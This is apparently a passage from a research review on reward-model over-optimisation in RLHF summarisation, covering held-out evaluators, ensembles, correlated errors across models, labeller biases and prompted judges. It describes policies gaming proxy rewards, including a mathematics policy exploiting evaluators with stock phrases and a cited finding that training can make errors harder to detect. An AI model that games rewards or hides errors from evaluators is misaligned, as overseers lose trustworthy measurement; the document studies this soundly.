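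The summaries themselves give some support to PaLM-2. In one run, the reward was the average score of five 770-million-parameter models with different pretraining, and the penalty was at its weakest. The summaries doubled in length, and so did the longest stretch of text they shared with the post. In the human comparisons, preferred summaries were only slightly longer than rejected ones and copied only slightly more. T5-XXL gave the policy from this run an average score of 2.04, higher than it gave any policy trained on the same reward with a stronger penalty. Stiennon and colleagues had restricted the length of reference summaries because length can be mistaken for quality, though some readers may like a summary twice as long.

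### Giving the evaluator its own labels

If shared labels are the problem, one remedy is to train the evaluator on different labels. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) did this for a chat assistant in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They split their human comparisons in half and trained separate reward models on each half. They then trained policies against a model from one half and scored the results with models from the other. The reward models came in seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters.

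In every run the two scores agreed closely at first and later diverged, with the held-out model giving the lower score. Larger reward models withstood more optimisation. Comparing the two scores works like an ordinary held-out test set and detects a real problem without new human judgements.

A held-out half protects only against errors that come from the particular pairs in the other half. If a few labellers chose answers containing some odd phrase, and most of those answers landed in the proxy's half, the proxy may learn to reward the phrase, but the held-out model probably won't. A habit common to all the crowdworkers, however, appears in both halves. Bai and colleagues also pretrained every reward model on text, then on comparisons made from Stack Exchange, Reddit and Wikipedia, before finetuning it on human feedback. Dividing the data separates the models only in this last stage.

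In the example above, the proxy score rises by 1 and the evaluator's by 0.75, so the gap between them is 0.25, but the proxy actually overstates the improvement by 0.5. The gap measures only the error that the proxy doesn't share with the evaluator, so it is a lower limit on over-optimisation. The paper warns that these experiments "are not conclusive" because the two models may fail in correlated ways. Its further claim that the held-out model "doesn't suffer from this problem" is less careful.

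Bai and colleagues also had crowdworkers talk to saved versions of a later set of policies and choose between their replies. The reward model had predicted much larger improvements than the crowdworkers' choices showed. Much of this discrepancy arose because the predictions used single replies to existing conversations, while the crowdworkers held whole conversations with the policies. These predictions also came from the proxy and not from a held-out model, so the discrepancy doesn't measure the error that two halves share.

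### Can an ensemble expose its own errors?

An ensemble combines the scores of several reward models. Eisenstein and colleagues used ensembles of five 3-billion-parameter models to choose the best of 64 summaries, then used T5-XXL to compare the chosen summaries with the starting policy's. The win rate was 85.3% for a single reward model, 87.3% for ensembles whose models had the same pretraining, and 90% for ensembles whose models had different pretraining.

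The small example suggests why the gains are modest. Averaging five proxies cuts the variance of the private error from 0.5 to 0.1 but leaves the variance of the shared error at 0.5. For the same number of draws, the gain in quality rises by about 12%, and even an infinite ensemble would raise it by only 15%. Different pretraining helps because it turns some of the shared error into private error, which averaging can remove.

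Eisenstein and colleagues tried penalising summaries on which the reward models disagreed, either by taking the lowest score in the ensemble or by subtracting the standard deviation of the scores from their mean. On TL;DR, these rules did slightly better than the plain average for the smaller reward models, but the average was usually at or near the top. All the models rewarded longer summaries, so there was no disagreement about length to penalise. The same thing happened on a dialogue task with lists, which made up about 8% of the answers in the human comparisons. After training, they made up roughly half of the answers for three of the five reward models, and for the ensemble too.

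Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, had already found that ensemble disagreement predicted error poorly on TL;DR. They built each ensemble from one pretrained network, giving every member a new random output layer and a random half of the comparisons. To measure the true error, they trained another reward model on all the human data and used it to generate the labels, so it was in effect a gold reward model. They then compared the ensemble's disagreement on each pair with how far the ensemble's prediction was from the gold model's. The rank correlation was 0.25 with three members and at most 0.36 with 42, so disagreement explained no more than about 13% of the variation in error.

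Using disagreement between ensemble members to choose 4,096 pairs for people to label gave no significant improvement over choosing them at random. Gleave and Irving suspected that the members were too similar because they came from one pretrained model, but they did not vary the pretraining. The later T5 experiment varied it, and the results support their suspicion.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, derive the general result. For $J$ models with a shared error $S$ and private errors of equal variance $v$,

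$$\text{variance of the average error} = \operatorname{Var}(S) + \frac{v}{J}, \qquad \text{expected disagreement} = \frac{J-1}{J}\,v$$

where disagreement means the average squared distance of the models' scores from their mean. With five models and the variances used above, the average error has a variance of 0.6 and the disagreement is 0.4. If the shared error had ten times the variance, the first number would rise to 5.1 and the second would still be 0.4. Another way to put it is that these five models reduce error as much as 1.7 independent ones would, and no number of them can do the work of more than two.

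Collecting more scores doesn't reveal a mistake that all the reward models share. Afrin and Shihab prove this by showing that adding any quantity $h$ to a summary's quality and subtracting the same $h$ from every model's error leaves all the scores unchanged. Suppose five reward models all give a long summary an extra point. The scores would be the same whether the summary is one point better or all five models overrate length by one point. Only a measurement from outside the ensemble can distinguish the two cases.

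The outside measurement needs to be accurate, though. If one labeller rates a summary too low, subtracting that rating from each model's score makes every model look too generous, exactly as if the models shared an error. Two outside measurements with independent errors can correct for this, and their errors are more likely to be independent if the measurements come from different methods.

### Averaging weights, and scoring with the labeller

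Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024), in *WARM*, finetune several reward models from one pretrained network and average their weights instead of their scores. The result is a single network that takes no more compute to run than one reward model. The models must share the same pretraining, because averaging the weights of separately pretrained networks usually doesn't produce a working network.

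In Ramé and colleagues' simplified analysis, averaging reward models' weights suppresses errors that only some of the models make better than averaging their scores does, but it is no better at removing errors they all share. If a training run learns to use some feature of a summary with probability $p$, that feature's influence is proportional to $p$ when scores are averaged and to $p^2$ when weights are averaged. A quirk that one run in five learns therefore drops from 0.2 to 0.04, while a length bias that every run learns stays at 1. Ramé and colleagues acknowledge that if all the reward models rely mainly on length, the averaged one probably will too.

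They tested the method on TL;DR, with labels from PaLM-L, a large Google model, rather than from people. The reward models were PaLM-XXS networks, and the evaluators were two other PaLM models.

One evaluator was a "control" reward model, a PaLM-XS network larger than the proxies and pretrained separately. Its accuracy was 80.1% on pairs of summaries from policies that had not supplied the training data. As training continued, the control score rose and then collapsed, and averaging more reward models delayed the collapse, so the control model does not share every weakness of the proxies. But its 80.1% appears to measure agreement with PaLM-L, which supplied the experiment's labels. The policies it scored were also PaLM-XS models.

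The other evaluator was PaLM-L itself. In the paper's headline result, it preferred a policy trained on an average of six reward models to one trained on the best single reward model 79.4% of the time. This is a sound gold-model experiment if the ground truth is PaLM-L's preferences, but if it is human preferences, PaLM-L's mistakes affect both the proxy's labels and the final evaluation. Ramé and colleagues cite earlier work in which PaLM-L performed about as well as human labellers. That supports the labels on average, but it doesn't show that PaLM-L and people would reject the same summaries after a policy has been optimised against PaLM-L's preferences.

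The table compares what the evaluators had in common with the proxies.

| Evaluator | Source of its preferences | Pretraining | Did it detect over-optimisation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out reward model (Bai and colleagues) | Same crowdworkers, different comparisons | Same stages | Yes, as a growing gap from the proxy |
| T5-XXL (Eisenstein and colleagues) | Same comparisons | Same model family | Yes with smaller proxies, no with the 3-billion-parameter ones on TL;DR |
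| PaLM-2 judge (Eisenstein and colleagues) | A written prompt | Different family | Yes, even with the 3-billion-parameter proxies |
| PaLM-XS control model (Ramé and colleagues) | Probably PaLM-L's labels | Same family, separate run | Yes |
| PaLM-L (Ramé and colleagues) | It supplied the proxy's labels | Same family | Yes |

We can't rank all five evaluators from these results, because the three experiments used different proxies and amounts of optimisation. We can compare evaluators directly only within the T5 and WARM experiments, since in each, two evaluators scored the same policies.

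### Do models from different developers make different mistakes?

Using an evaluator from another company should remove some shared error, but perhaps less than one would expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random among the three wrong options. In a larger set of 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

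Models from the same developer or with the same architecture shared more errors. More accurate models did too, even when they came from different developers. So a stronger evaluator may make fewer errors overall but share a larger fraction of them with the proxy.

Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the answer key for grading other models. This inflated the scores of models less accurate than the grader, because a wrong answer counted as right whenever the grader had made the same mistake. The inflation was often larger for models from the grader's developer. Models more accurate than the grader scored too low, because they lost marks wherever they were right and the grader was wrong.

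Other measures of correlated error can be misleading. In the same paper, 20 models rated how well CVs matched job descriptions, and two models' deviations from a human rating typically correlated at about 0.65. Part of this correlation may come from mistakes in the human rating, which affect both models' deviations.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports even higher correlations, between 0.74 and 0.82, for the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions. Error here is the forecast probability minus the outcome (0 or 1). If all three models correctly give an event a 70% chance and it doesn't happen, each has an error of 0.7, though none of them made a mistake. Three perfect forecasters would have perfectly correlated errors by this measure, so the figures are weak evidence of shared mistakes. The multiple-choice results are more convincing because those questions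 have known answers, apart from any faults in the answer key.

None of these experiments trained a policy to exploit the shared errors. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) did so on school mathematics problems, where they could check every answer. They asked four small models from different developers whether a solution was correct, and rewarded the policy with the average log-probability of "Yes". One of the four was the policy itself, and the other three stayed fixed.

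With four separately developed models as evaluators, accuracy improved at first. With longer training, the reward kept rising while accuracy fell, much as it had with a single evaluator. The policy had learned patterns that most of the evaluators accepted even though the solutions were wrong. In the single-evaluator runs, such patterns included stock phrases like "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer". The evaluators were small prompted models judging mathematics, so the result may not carry over to reward models for summaries. But it shows that separately developed models can share a weakness that a policy learns to exploit.

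### When is a related evaluator good enough?

A fall in a related evaluator's score is stronger evidence than a rise. Optimising the proxy tends to increase the error it shares with the evaluator, which inflates the evaluator's score. If that score falls anyway, quality has probably fallen by even more. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained TL;DR policies on single 220-million-parameter reward models, the average score from T5-XXL, an evaluator that shared those models' labels, dropped from −0.40 at a penalty coefficient of 0.1 to −1.78 at 0.01. The main exception would be an evaluator that, unlike the proxy, penalises some harmless style the policy has adopted.

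An evaluator that shares the proxy's errors can still rank methods correctly. In the small example, the gain it measures is 1.5 times the true gain for both a single proxy and an average of five, so the better method gets the higher score. This holds because both methods have the same shared error. The T5 experiment fits this pattern, since T5-XXL and PaLM-2 both gave ensembles higher scores than single reward models, although their results differed on over-optimisation.

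The ranking can fail if one proxy is more closely related to the evaluator than another. Suppose a proxy from a different model family shares no error with the evaluator and has a private error with a variance of 0.8. It is more accurate than the original proxy, whose shared and private errors have a total variance of 1. Each standard deviation of selection on the proxy score would produce the following gains.

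| Proxy | True gain in quality | Gain on the related evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Original, shares an error with the evaluator | 0.71 | 1.06 |
| From another family, no shared error | 0.75 | 0.75 |

The evaluator ranks the better proxy far below the worse one. A related evaluator is therefore reasonably safe for comparing two ways of training a reward model from the same base model and labels. It is much less safe for comparing reward models from different developers, or for comparing human labels with labels from a model that resembles the evaluator.

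Comparing policies that have been optimised by different amounts is risky even with a single proxy. A policy that moves further from the starting policy has more opportunity to exploit an error shared by the proxy and the evaluator, so more of its measured gain may be false. Two methods are easier to compare at a similar KL divergence. A related evaluator is also a poor guide for choosing the penalty. With the 3-billion-parameter reward models, T5-XXL's scores were highest at the weakest penalty tried, although the win rates judged by PaLM-2 were already falling.

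## Do human preferences between summaries measure their quality?

A reward model that predicted labellers' choices perfectly would also learn any bad habit the labellers share. If the same labellers then judged the finished policy, they would approve of the result. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues encountered this problem at OpenAI in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), a year before the main TL;DR experiment.

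"Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences" describes training GPT-2, a language model with 774 million parameters, on 60,000 labels, most of them a labeller's choice of the best of four summaries. Labellers preferred the trained model's summaries to the reference summaries on 96% of Reddit posts and 84% of news articles. The researchers found these figures worrying because the model copied whole sentences 71% of the time on Reddit and 98% on news.

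The researchers also checked 30 summaries from each model for accuracy, counting a summary as accurate if the post supported everything in it. The table gives the Reddit results.

| Compared with the copying policy | Accurate summaries | Posts on which labellers preferred the copying policy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 without finetuning | 6 of 30 | 96% |
| GPT-2 finetuned on reference summaries | 8 of 30 | 97% |
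| The same model, then trained on human feedback | 11 of 30 | 80% |
| Reference summaries | not counted | 96% |
| First three sentences of the post | not counted | 45% |

The copying policy's summaries were accurate in 26 of 30 cases, so labellers had a good reason to prefer them to the other models' summaries. Under the labelling instructions, a summary was bad if it included information that wasn't in the post, but the instructions did not mention copying, which is the easiest way to stay accurate.

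Ziegler and colleagues did not think this was the whole explanation, because labellers also preferred the first three sentences of a post to the reference summary 97% of the time. They suspected that some labellers mainly checked for copying, which is quick to do, and concluded that the labellers were not judging the kind of quality the researchers wanted the model to learn.

The labellers may have been right to prefer copied text for news articles. Stiennon and colleagues later examined 143 comparisons between an article's first three sentences and its reference summary. In 20 of them, labellers had rated the copied sentences at least three points higher on a seven-point scale. Thirteen of those 20 reference summaries left out a key point, and ten contained information that was not in the article. The researchers judged the labellers' ratings reasonable. A preference for copied text therefore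 doesn't prove that labellers were careless, although the 2019 project did no similar check on Reddit posts.

### The part of the error that a gold model leaves out

Let $r$ be a summary's proxy reward, $\ell$ the score that would reproduce labellers' choices, and $q$ its quality as the researchers intended it, all on the same scale. The proxy's error then has two parts:

$$r - q = (r - \ell) + (\ell - q)$$

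More comparisons or a larger reward model can shrink $r - \ell$, but fitting the labels better doesn't change $\ell - q$. In a relabelling experiment, the gold model's score replaces $\ell$, so the experiment measures only how far the proxy departs from the gold model. Gao and colleagues call this the main limitation of their synthetic design and give the example of labellers who choose an option that only appears to match what they want. In an earlier robotics experiment, a simulated hand trained on human feedback learned to look as if it were grasping a ball.

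Having the same labellers judge the finished policy does not measure $\ell - q$ either. Ziegler and colleagues call such an evaluation "perilous", because it shows that the policy has learned what labellers choose but not that their choices capture what matters.

### What changed in 2020

In the 2019 project, labellers worked while the policy was training, so their answers were needed quickly. By the time the labelling company, Scale AI, identified a poor worker, the reward model might already have been trained on some of that person's choices. On TL;DR, an author and a labeller picked the same best summary out of four only 38% of the time, according to the paper's appendix (the main text gives 46%), while two authors agreed 61% of the time.

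Stiennon and colleagues collected labels in large batches instead. They recruited people through the freelancing site Upwork and two labelling companies, and paid them to complete a training course. For some practice comparisons, labellers immediately saw which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The researchers kept labellers who were fast enough and agreed with them often enough. The researchers then answered questions in a shared chat room, held office hours and dismissed the weakest performers. They paid by the hour rather than per comparison, which presumably made shortcuts less tempting.

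The final 6.7-billion-parameter policy copied slightly less than its starting policy. About 46% of the word pairs in its summaries matched the post in order, compared with 49% before reward training. Better labelling may not be the only reason the 2020 policies copied less, because they had already learned from reference summaries before reward training. The one 2019 policy that started this way copied whole sentences only 6% of the time on Reddit, even with the old labels.

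The new labellers still tended to prefer summaries that copied more, but so did the researchers. For pairs from the smaller starting policy, labellers chose the summary that copied more 58% of the time and researchers did so 62% of the time, a difference within the margin of error. This suggests that the labellers had learned the researchers' standard, as intended, but it doesn't show whether Reddit readers would apply the same standard. The labellers' instructions included a table translating Reddit slang, so at least some labellers were probably not regular Reddit readers.

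Stiennon and colleagues thought it fairly straightforward to decide what makes a good summary. They warned that researchers' own labels are probably not an appropriate gold standard for tasks on which people disagree more about what a model should do. For those tasks, they said, the groups affected should help define good behaviour.

### What does one number hide?

To find out what had improved, Stiennon and colleagues had labellers rate summaries from 1 to 7 on four scales.

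- **Coverage:** how much of the post's important information the summary includes.
- **Accuracy:** whether the post supports the summary's statements. Any unsupported statement, however small, limits the rating to 5.
- **Coherence:** how easy the summary is to understand on its own.
- **Overall quality:** how well the summary represents the post, taking in the other three and anything else the labeller thinks important.

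The 6.7-billion-parameter policy trained on human feedback received the top overall rating for 45% of its summaries, compared with 20% for the finetuned model of the same size and 23% for the reference summaries. It scored higher than the finetuned model on every scale, with the largest gain in coverage.

Across the policies, overall ratings rose and fell with coverage. Every policy scored highly on coherence, so coherence could not explain much of the difference in their overall ratings, even if labellers cared about it a lot. A new policy that wrote unreadable summaries with excellent coverage might get low overall ratings.

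A single score also hides the reason for a disagreement. Suppose all seven labellers of the wedding post gave summary A a 6 for coverage and a 4 for accuracy, and summary B a 3 and a 7. (These ratings are invented, but they match the researchers' description of the two summaries.) A labeller who gives coverage a weight of $w$ and accuracy a weight of $1-w$ prefers A if

$$6w + 4(1-w) > 3w + 7(1-w) \quad\Rightarrow\quad w > 0.5$$

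The vote of four to three could come from seven people who agree about everything in both summaries except how much accuracy matters. It could also come from people who all want the same thing, some of whom misread the post. More votes would measure the split more precisely but wouldn't show which explanation is right. Careful rereading can correct a misreading but not a difference in priorities. A policy trained on the combined votes will shift towards summaries like A for everyone, including readers who prefer B.

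The weight given to each criterion can also change with the dataset. For news articles, Stiennon and colleagues told labellers to care less about fluent sentences, because the reference summaries had originally been bullet points, and less about whether the summary served the same purpose as the article, which had been important for Reddit posts. The same summary could therefore deserve different ratings under the two sets of instructions.

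### How much of the improvement is length?

The trained policies wrote longer summaries than the reference summaries, because labellers preferred summaries near the top of the permitted length range. To estimate how much this helped, Stiennon and colleagues fitted a regression to the human comparisons. It has the form

$$\log\frac{P(A \text{ preferred})}{P(B \text{ preferred})} = \theta_A - \theta_B + \gamma \log\frac{\text{length of } A}{\text{length of } B}$$

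where $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$ measure how much labellers like the two policies and $\gamma$ measures the effect of length. Setting the two lengths equal removes the last term and leaves an estimate of how often labellers would prefer policy A at the same length.

After correcting for summary length, the preference for the human-feedback policies over the reference summaries fell by about five percentage points, to about 65% for the 6.7-billion-parameter policy. Length also accounted for about a third of that policy's advantage over the finetuned model of the same size. Most of the improvement remains, but a comparison that ignores length overstates it considerably.

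The five-point drop does not require a strong preference for length. Going from 70% to 65% reduces the odds from 2.33 to 1.86, a factor of about 1.26. If $\gamma$ were 1, summaries about a quarter longer than the references would produce the drop.

It is harder to say whether the correction removes a bias or a real improvement. The correction is right if labellers simply found longer summaries more impressive, but it takes away credit the policy deserves if they preferred length only because it brought better coverage. The regression includes length but not coverage, so it can't separate these cases. Stiennon and colleagues describe the trade-off between length and coverage within the token limit as an arbitrary decision.

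The share of a rating gap that length explains can also depend on how it is calculated. On news articles, summaries from the 6.7-billion-parameter human-feedback policy averaged 175 characters and an overall rating of 5.25, while those from the model finetuned on Reddit summaries averaged 127 characters and a rating of 4.41. Ratings rose by 0.87 points per extra 100 characters for the first policy but only 0.38 for the second. The 48-character difference therefore explains half of the gap in ratings at the first rate and about a fifth at the second, and neither rate is obviously the correct one.

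Asking more labellers about each pair does not remove a shared preference for length. When both summaries came from the trained 6.7-billion-parameter policy, a single labeller chose the longer one 55.8% of the time, while the majority of three or more labellers chose it 80% of the time. The 80% figure has a standard error of 8.9 points, which implies only about 20 pairs, so the size of the difference is very uncertain. But majority votes would produce this pattern if labellers shared a preference for longer summaries and random disagreement had been hiding it in their individual choices.

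### What happens when accuracy is the only target?

A single overall score mixes several qualities, so an experimenter might try rewarding the most important one directly. Eisenstein and colleagues did this with a task from Roit and colleagues (2023), in which a policy learns to write summaries that are factually consistent with their sources, which were news articles from the XSum dataset. The reward came from models trained to judge whether one text follows from another (natural language inference), rather than from people's preferences between summaries.

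During training, the summaries quickly became shorter and fewer of them contained numbers, both with every individual reward model and with the ensemble. Combining reward models helped only slightly on this task. Eisenstein and colleagues attribute this to all the models rewarding the same simple strategy of writing very little.

They describe this as reward hacking, but the reward models need not have made any mistakes. If each claim a policy writes has an independent 90% chance of being correct, a summary with three claims is fully accurate 73% of the time, and one with five claims 59% of the time. Numbers are especially risky because a small slip makes them false. A policy rewarded only for avoiding errors should therefore leave out claims it could get wrong, even if a reader would want to know them.

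In the same research project, summaries became longer on TL;DR, where the reward came from overall preferences. The two policies' summaries changed length in opposite directions because the policies were rewarded for different things, so we can't tell from length alone whether either policy's summaries improved.

Ziegler's policy also stayed accurate by copying, which kept more detail than writing very short summaries. Rewarding coverage would discourage very short summaries, and penalising copying would discourage copying. But someone would then have to decide how much accuracy to give up for a certain amount of coverage, and labellers make the same choice of weights when they give an overall preference.

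### Can human feedback make mistakes harder to notice?

Labellers can only penalise the errors they notice, so training could also reward a policy for making its errors less visible. *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (Gehrmann, 2025) cites a finding by Wen and colleagues, first released in 2024, that reinforcement learning can produce errors that people find increasingly hard to detect. Wen and colleagues ran their experiments on question answering and programming. Critics later objected to how those experiments were set up, which makes it less clear how often ordinary training would have this effect. Neither the original work nor the criticism concerns summarisation.

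The 2019 copying policy exploited labellers' tastes or shortcuts, but most of its summaries were true, so it is not an example of training that produces misleading summaries. To test for that, researchers would need to identify false summaries by some reliable method, then compare how often labellers accept them before and after training. The 2020 accuracy ratings can't settle this because they came from labellers, who might have missed the same errors when choosing between summaries.

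The danger is probably smaller for TL;DR than for many other tasks, because the posts are short enough for a labeller to check every statement in a summary within a few minutes. A policy summarising a book or a long technical report would have many more chances to make a mistake that nobody catches.

### Are reward models a kind of evaluation metric?

Researchers in automatic evaluation have faced many of these problems before. Gehrmann argues that evaluation metrics and reward models are essentially the same kind of object. Both give a text a score meant to match human judgement, but metrics are used to measure systems and reward models to train them. Metrics also tend to measure a narrower and more clearly defined quality, such as whether an article supports a summary.

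The two research communities seldom cite each other. Gehrmann sampled up to 300 papers per field for each year from 2021 to 2025 and found that less than 10% of citations were between fields. He identified fields by keywords in titles and abstracts, so this is a rough estimate. He also points out that Stiennon and colleagues tested ROUGE against their human preference data but did not test the newer metrics, which compare meaning instead of shared words.

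In a small experiment, Gehrmann asked general language models whether news articles supported their summaries, using the same instructions that human raters had received. The models' answers correlated with the human ratings at between 0.42 and 0.50, compared with 0.59 for an older model trained specifically on such ratings. The older model may be better at checking summaries. It may also have learned the raters' habits, which would raise its correlation without making it better at the task.

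Two of the strongest general models gave the same answer 89% of the time, more often than human raters agreed with each other (73%). The models in the experiment matched the human rating on only 70% to 74% of summaries, so those two both contradicted the rater on between a fifth and a quarter of the summaries. In those cases the two models may have made the same mistake, or the rater may be wrong.

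Gehrmann wants the two fields to share methods and test data, but not to merge, partly because of Goodhart's law.

### Could quality mean the information a summary preserves?

Another approach is to define a good summary by what someone can do with it. *MaxIM* (Jeong, Tennenholtz and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to read scientific papers in 500-token pieces while keeping a running summary of at most 500 tokens. A separate language model then answered multiple-choice questions about the paper using only the final summary. The training used no human preferences between summaries.

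Let $z$ be the summary, $Y$ the correct answers, and $H$ the previous summary together with the latest piece of text. Besides a reward for doing well on the final task, the method uses two scores based on probabilities from a language model $q$:

$$r_{\text{information}} = \frac{1}{|Y|}\log\frac{q(Y \mid z)}{q(Y)}, \qquad r_{\text{grounding}} = \frac{1}{|z|}\log\frac{q(z \mid H)}{q(z)}$$

Here $|Y|$ and $|z|$ are lengths in tokens. The information score is high if the correct answers are much more probable with the summary than without it. The grounding score is high if the summary is much more probable given the text than without it. Jeong and colleagues argue that the information score is unsafe to use alone, because a policy could invent plausible statements that happen to make the correct answers more probable.

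Each correct answer earned one point and each wrong answer lost a third of a point, with no penalty for declining to answer. The full method scored 66.4%, compared with 54.4% for training on the final task alone and 51.5% for the version without the grounding score. However, invented or distorted claims were rare in the paper summaries even without the grounding score (0.6%) and were more common with it (1.1%). The grounding score had the expected benefit only in a second task, where the model kept notes on what a user wanted during a conversation and the rate of such claims fell from 6.5% to 4.3%.

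The results also show that preferences can disagree with measures of preserved information. GPT-4.1 judged whether each method's paper summaries were more useful than an untrained baseline's. It preferred the summaries from an earlier method, MemAgent, 80.1% of the time and those from the new method 72.9% of the time, even though the new method scored 13.5 points higher on the questions. When GPT-4.1 compared the two methods directly, it preferred the new one. A win rate against a common baseline can therefore rank two methods in the wrong order, which is a concern for TL;DR experiments that compare every policy with the reference summaries.

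Applying this definition to TL;DR would mean choosing questions for each post. If the question about the wedding post is what the writer fears will happen at the dress shop, summary B is more useful. If it is whether she is having trouble with her bridal party, only summary A helps. Researchers could then check summaries without asking which ones people prefer, but the results would depend on who writes the questions and what they think a reader needs to know.

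## What can check or correct a learned evaluator?

An evaluator needs checking only if its scores are meant to estimate what people would say. When an experiment defines a gold model's scores as the truth, there is nothing to correct. In other experiments, researchers often check a learned evaluator against a language model prompted to act as a judge, because this is cheaper than asking people. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2024) estimates that it is more than ten times cheaper.

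### How does a judge compare two summaries?

Lee and colleagues used Google's PaLM 2 models to label pairs of TL;DR summaries. Their prompt contains instructions, sometimes a few worked examples, then the post, the two summaries and an unfinished answer line. The researchers take the model's probabilities that the next token is "1" or "2" and rescale them to sum to one. If the log-probabilities for the wedding post were −0.5 for summary A and −1.4 for summary B, the model would give A a 71% chance of being the better summary. In a longer version, the model first writes an explanation, which the researchers add to the prompt before taking the probabilities.

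Other papers word the question differently, so their judges may measure different things. Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *RED*, ask GPT-4 to rate each summary from 1 to 10 for conciseness, relevance and completeness, then explain the ratings. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback to Improve Alignment*, ask GPT-4 to compare the summaries in one sentence and then choose one, and tell it that a good summary is precise and concise. Neither prompt explicitly asks whether the post supports the summary's claims, although OpenAI's labelling instructions had ranked accuracy above concision. Pace, Mallinson and colleagues (2024), in *West-of-N*, give GPT-4 five worked examples, including one in which a summary is rejected for "a major factual error".

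### Why swap the order?

Judges can favour a summary because of where it appears in the prompt. Lee and colleagues showed each pair of summaries to three sizes of PaLM 2 in both orders. The largest model chose the same position both times on 18% of pairs, the middle one on 21% and the smallest on 56%. When this happened, the largest model usually chose the first position and the two smaller ones usually chose the second.

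Suppose the largest model compares a new policy with an old one. On 82% of posts it judges the content and prefers the new policy 70% of the time. On the other 18% it goes by position, choosing the first summary 94% of the time, as PaLM 2 did. The new policy's win rate is then

$$0.82 \times 0.70 + 0.18 \times 0.94 = 74\%$$

if its summary always comes first, but only 58% if it always comes second. Averaging the two orders gives 66%. This removes the advantage of either position, but it doesn't recover a judgement of content on the 18% of posts where the judge made none. The result is still closer to 50% than the 70% it would have been without position bias. With the smallest model's rate of position bias, the average would be 59%.

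Showing each pair once in a random order gives the same win rate on average as showing it in both orders, but with more noise. Pace and colleagues query GPT-4 in both orders and, when comparing two trained policies directly, count a pair as a draw if the preference changes with the order. Li and colleagues instruct GPT-4 not to let the order affect its judgement, but checking whether the instruction worked requires swapping the order.

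### How well do prompted judges agree with people?

With its best prompt, the largest PaLM 2 model chose the same summary as the labeller on 78.0% of pairs. The middle model matched the labeller on 73.8% and the smallest on 62.7%. Lee and colleagues compare the 78% with the 73% to 77% agreement between people in the original TL;DR project and conclude that the largest model judges well. The comparison favours the model because they tested it only on pairs where the labeller had been highly confident, and people would probably also agree more often on those pairs.

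Small changes to the prompt mattered less than model size. A bare question gave 76.1% agreement, detailed instructions gave 77.4%, and also asking for an explanation gave 78.0%. But adding eight worked examples to the detailed instructions reduced agreement to 69.8%. A longer prompt is not necessarily better, and the only way to find out is to test it against human labels.

The best-known evidence for GPT-4 as a TL;DR judge comes from the 2023 paper that introduced DPO, in which GPT-4 agreed with people about as often as people agreed with each other. Liu, Xu and colleagues still cited that paper in December 2025 to justify using GPT-4. But an agreement rate applies to a particular model, prompt and set of summaries, so it is a poor guide to how a judge released in 2026 would do on summaries from a newly trained policy. The 2025 figures don't show that newer judges have solved the problem,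 because the general models Gehrmann used to check news summaries for factual support still disagreed with the human rater more than a quarter of the time.

A prompted judge can share some preferences with a reward model trained on human choices. Lee and colleagues trained a policy on PaLM 2's labels and noticed that several of its summaries ended with "How do I get over this?", which the posts had not asked. Reward models trained on the labellers' choices had similarly favoured pleas for advice. A judge that supplies the reward is also no longer an independent check. Lee and colleagues trained another policy directly on ratings from the smallest PaLM 2 model, and human evaluators preferred it to the starting policy 74% of the time.

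### What if two evaluators disagree?

Liu, Xu and colleagues' experiment shows how a second evaluator can change a conclusion. They trained TL;DR policies with PPO and with ReMax, a simpler reinforcement learning algorithm, and then applied a new method to each policy. The method finds training comparisons that seem responsible for poor summaries, reverses their effect on the reward model and trains the policy further. GPT-4 and an open reward model built on DeBERTa, a text model, each compared every policy with its starting policy. The table gives the win rates in per cent.

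| Training | Pythia 2.8B, DeBERTa | Pythia 2.8B, GPT-4 | Llama-2 7B, DeBERTa | Llama-2 7B, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 65.8 | 70.4 | 63.6 | 68.4 |
| ReMax | 62.7 | 71.2 | 69.6 | 67.9 |
| PPO, then the new method | 76.8 | 79.2 | 75.2 | 72.5 |
| ReMax, then the new method | 75.6 | 80.4 | 77.4 | 78.1 |

On Pythia, DeBERTa ranks PPO above ReMax, while GPT-4 ranks ReMax above PPO. On Llama-2, DeBERTa ranks ReMax higher and GPT-4 ranks PPO higher. If a researcher had used only one evaluator, the winner they reported for each model would have depended on which evaluator they chose.

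However, GPT-4's preferences here are very slight. The paper gives no error bars, so suppose each win rate comes from 1,000 posts. The difference between two win rates near 70% then has a standard error of about two percentage points if we treat the two samples as independent:

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.704 \times 0.296 + 0.712 \times 0.288}{1000}} \approx 0.020$$

GPT-4's gaps of 0.8 and 0.5 points are far smaller than one standard error, and it would take about 26,000 posts for the larger gap to reach two. DeBERTa's gaps are 3.1 and 6.0 points, or about 1.5 and 2.9 standard errors. At most, GPT-4's results support the conclusion that PPO and ReMax are about equally good, which still conflicts with DeBERTa's clear result in favour of ReMax on Llama-2. These standard errors cover only the choice of posts. Training each policy again with a different random seed could move the win rates further.

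The new method does better in all four comparisons under both evaluators, by 7.8 to 12.9 points with DeBERTa and 4.1 to 10.2 points with GPT-4. On 1,000 posts, the smallest gain would be two standard errors and the others about four or more. The new method's advantage is much better supported than any ranking of PPO and ReMax.

DeBERTa's scores are less independent as evidence for the new method than they look, because DeBERTa was also used to train it. Liu, Xu and colleagues had DeBERTa score each policy's summaries of 500 posts, and used 50 human judgements to set a threshold below which a summary counted as unsatisfactory. About a quarter of the summaries fell below it. The method used these to determine which training comparisons to reverse and which posts to use to improve the policy. Like the proxy, DeBERTa had also been trained on the TL;DR comparisons. A policy trained this way could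 therefore raise its DeBERTa score by learning to produce whatever DeBERTa happens to score highly.

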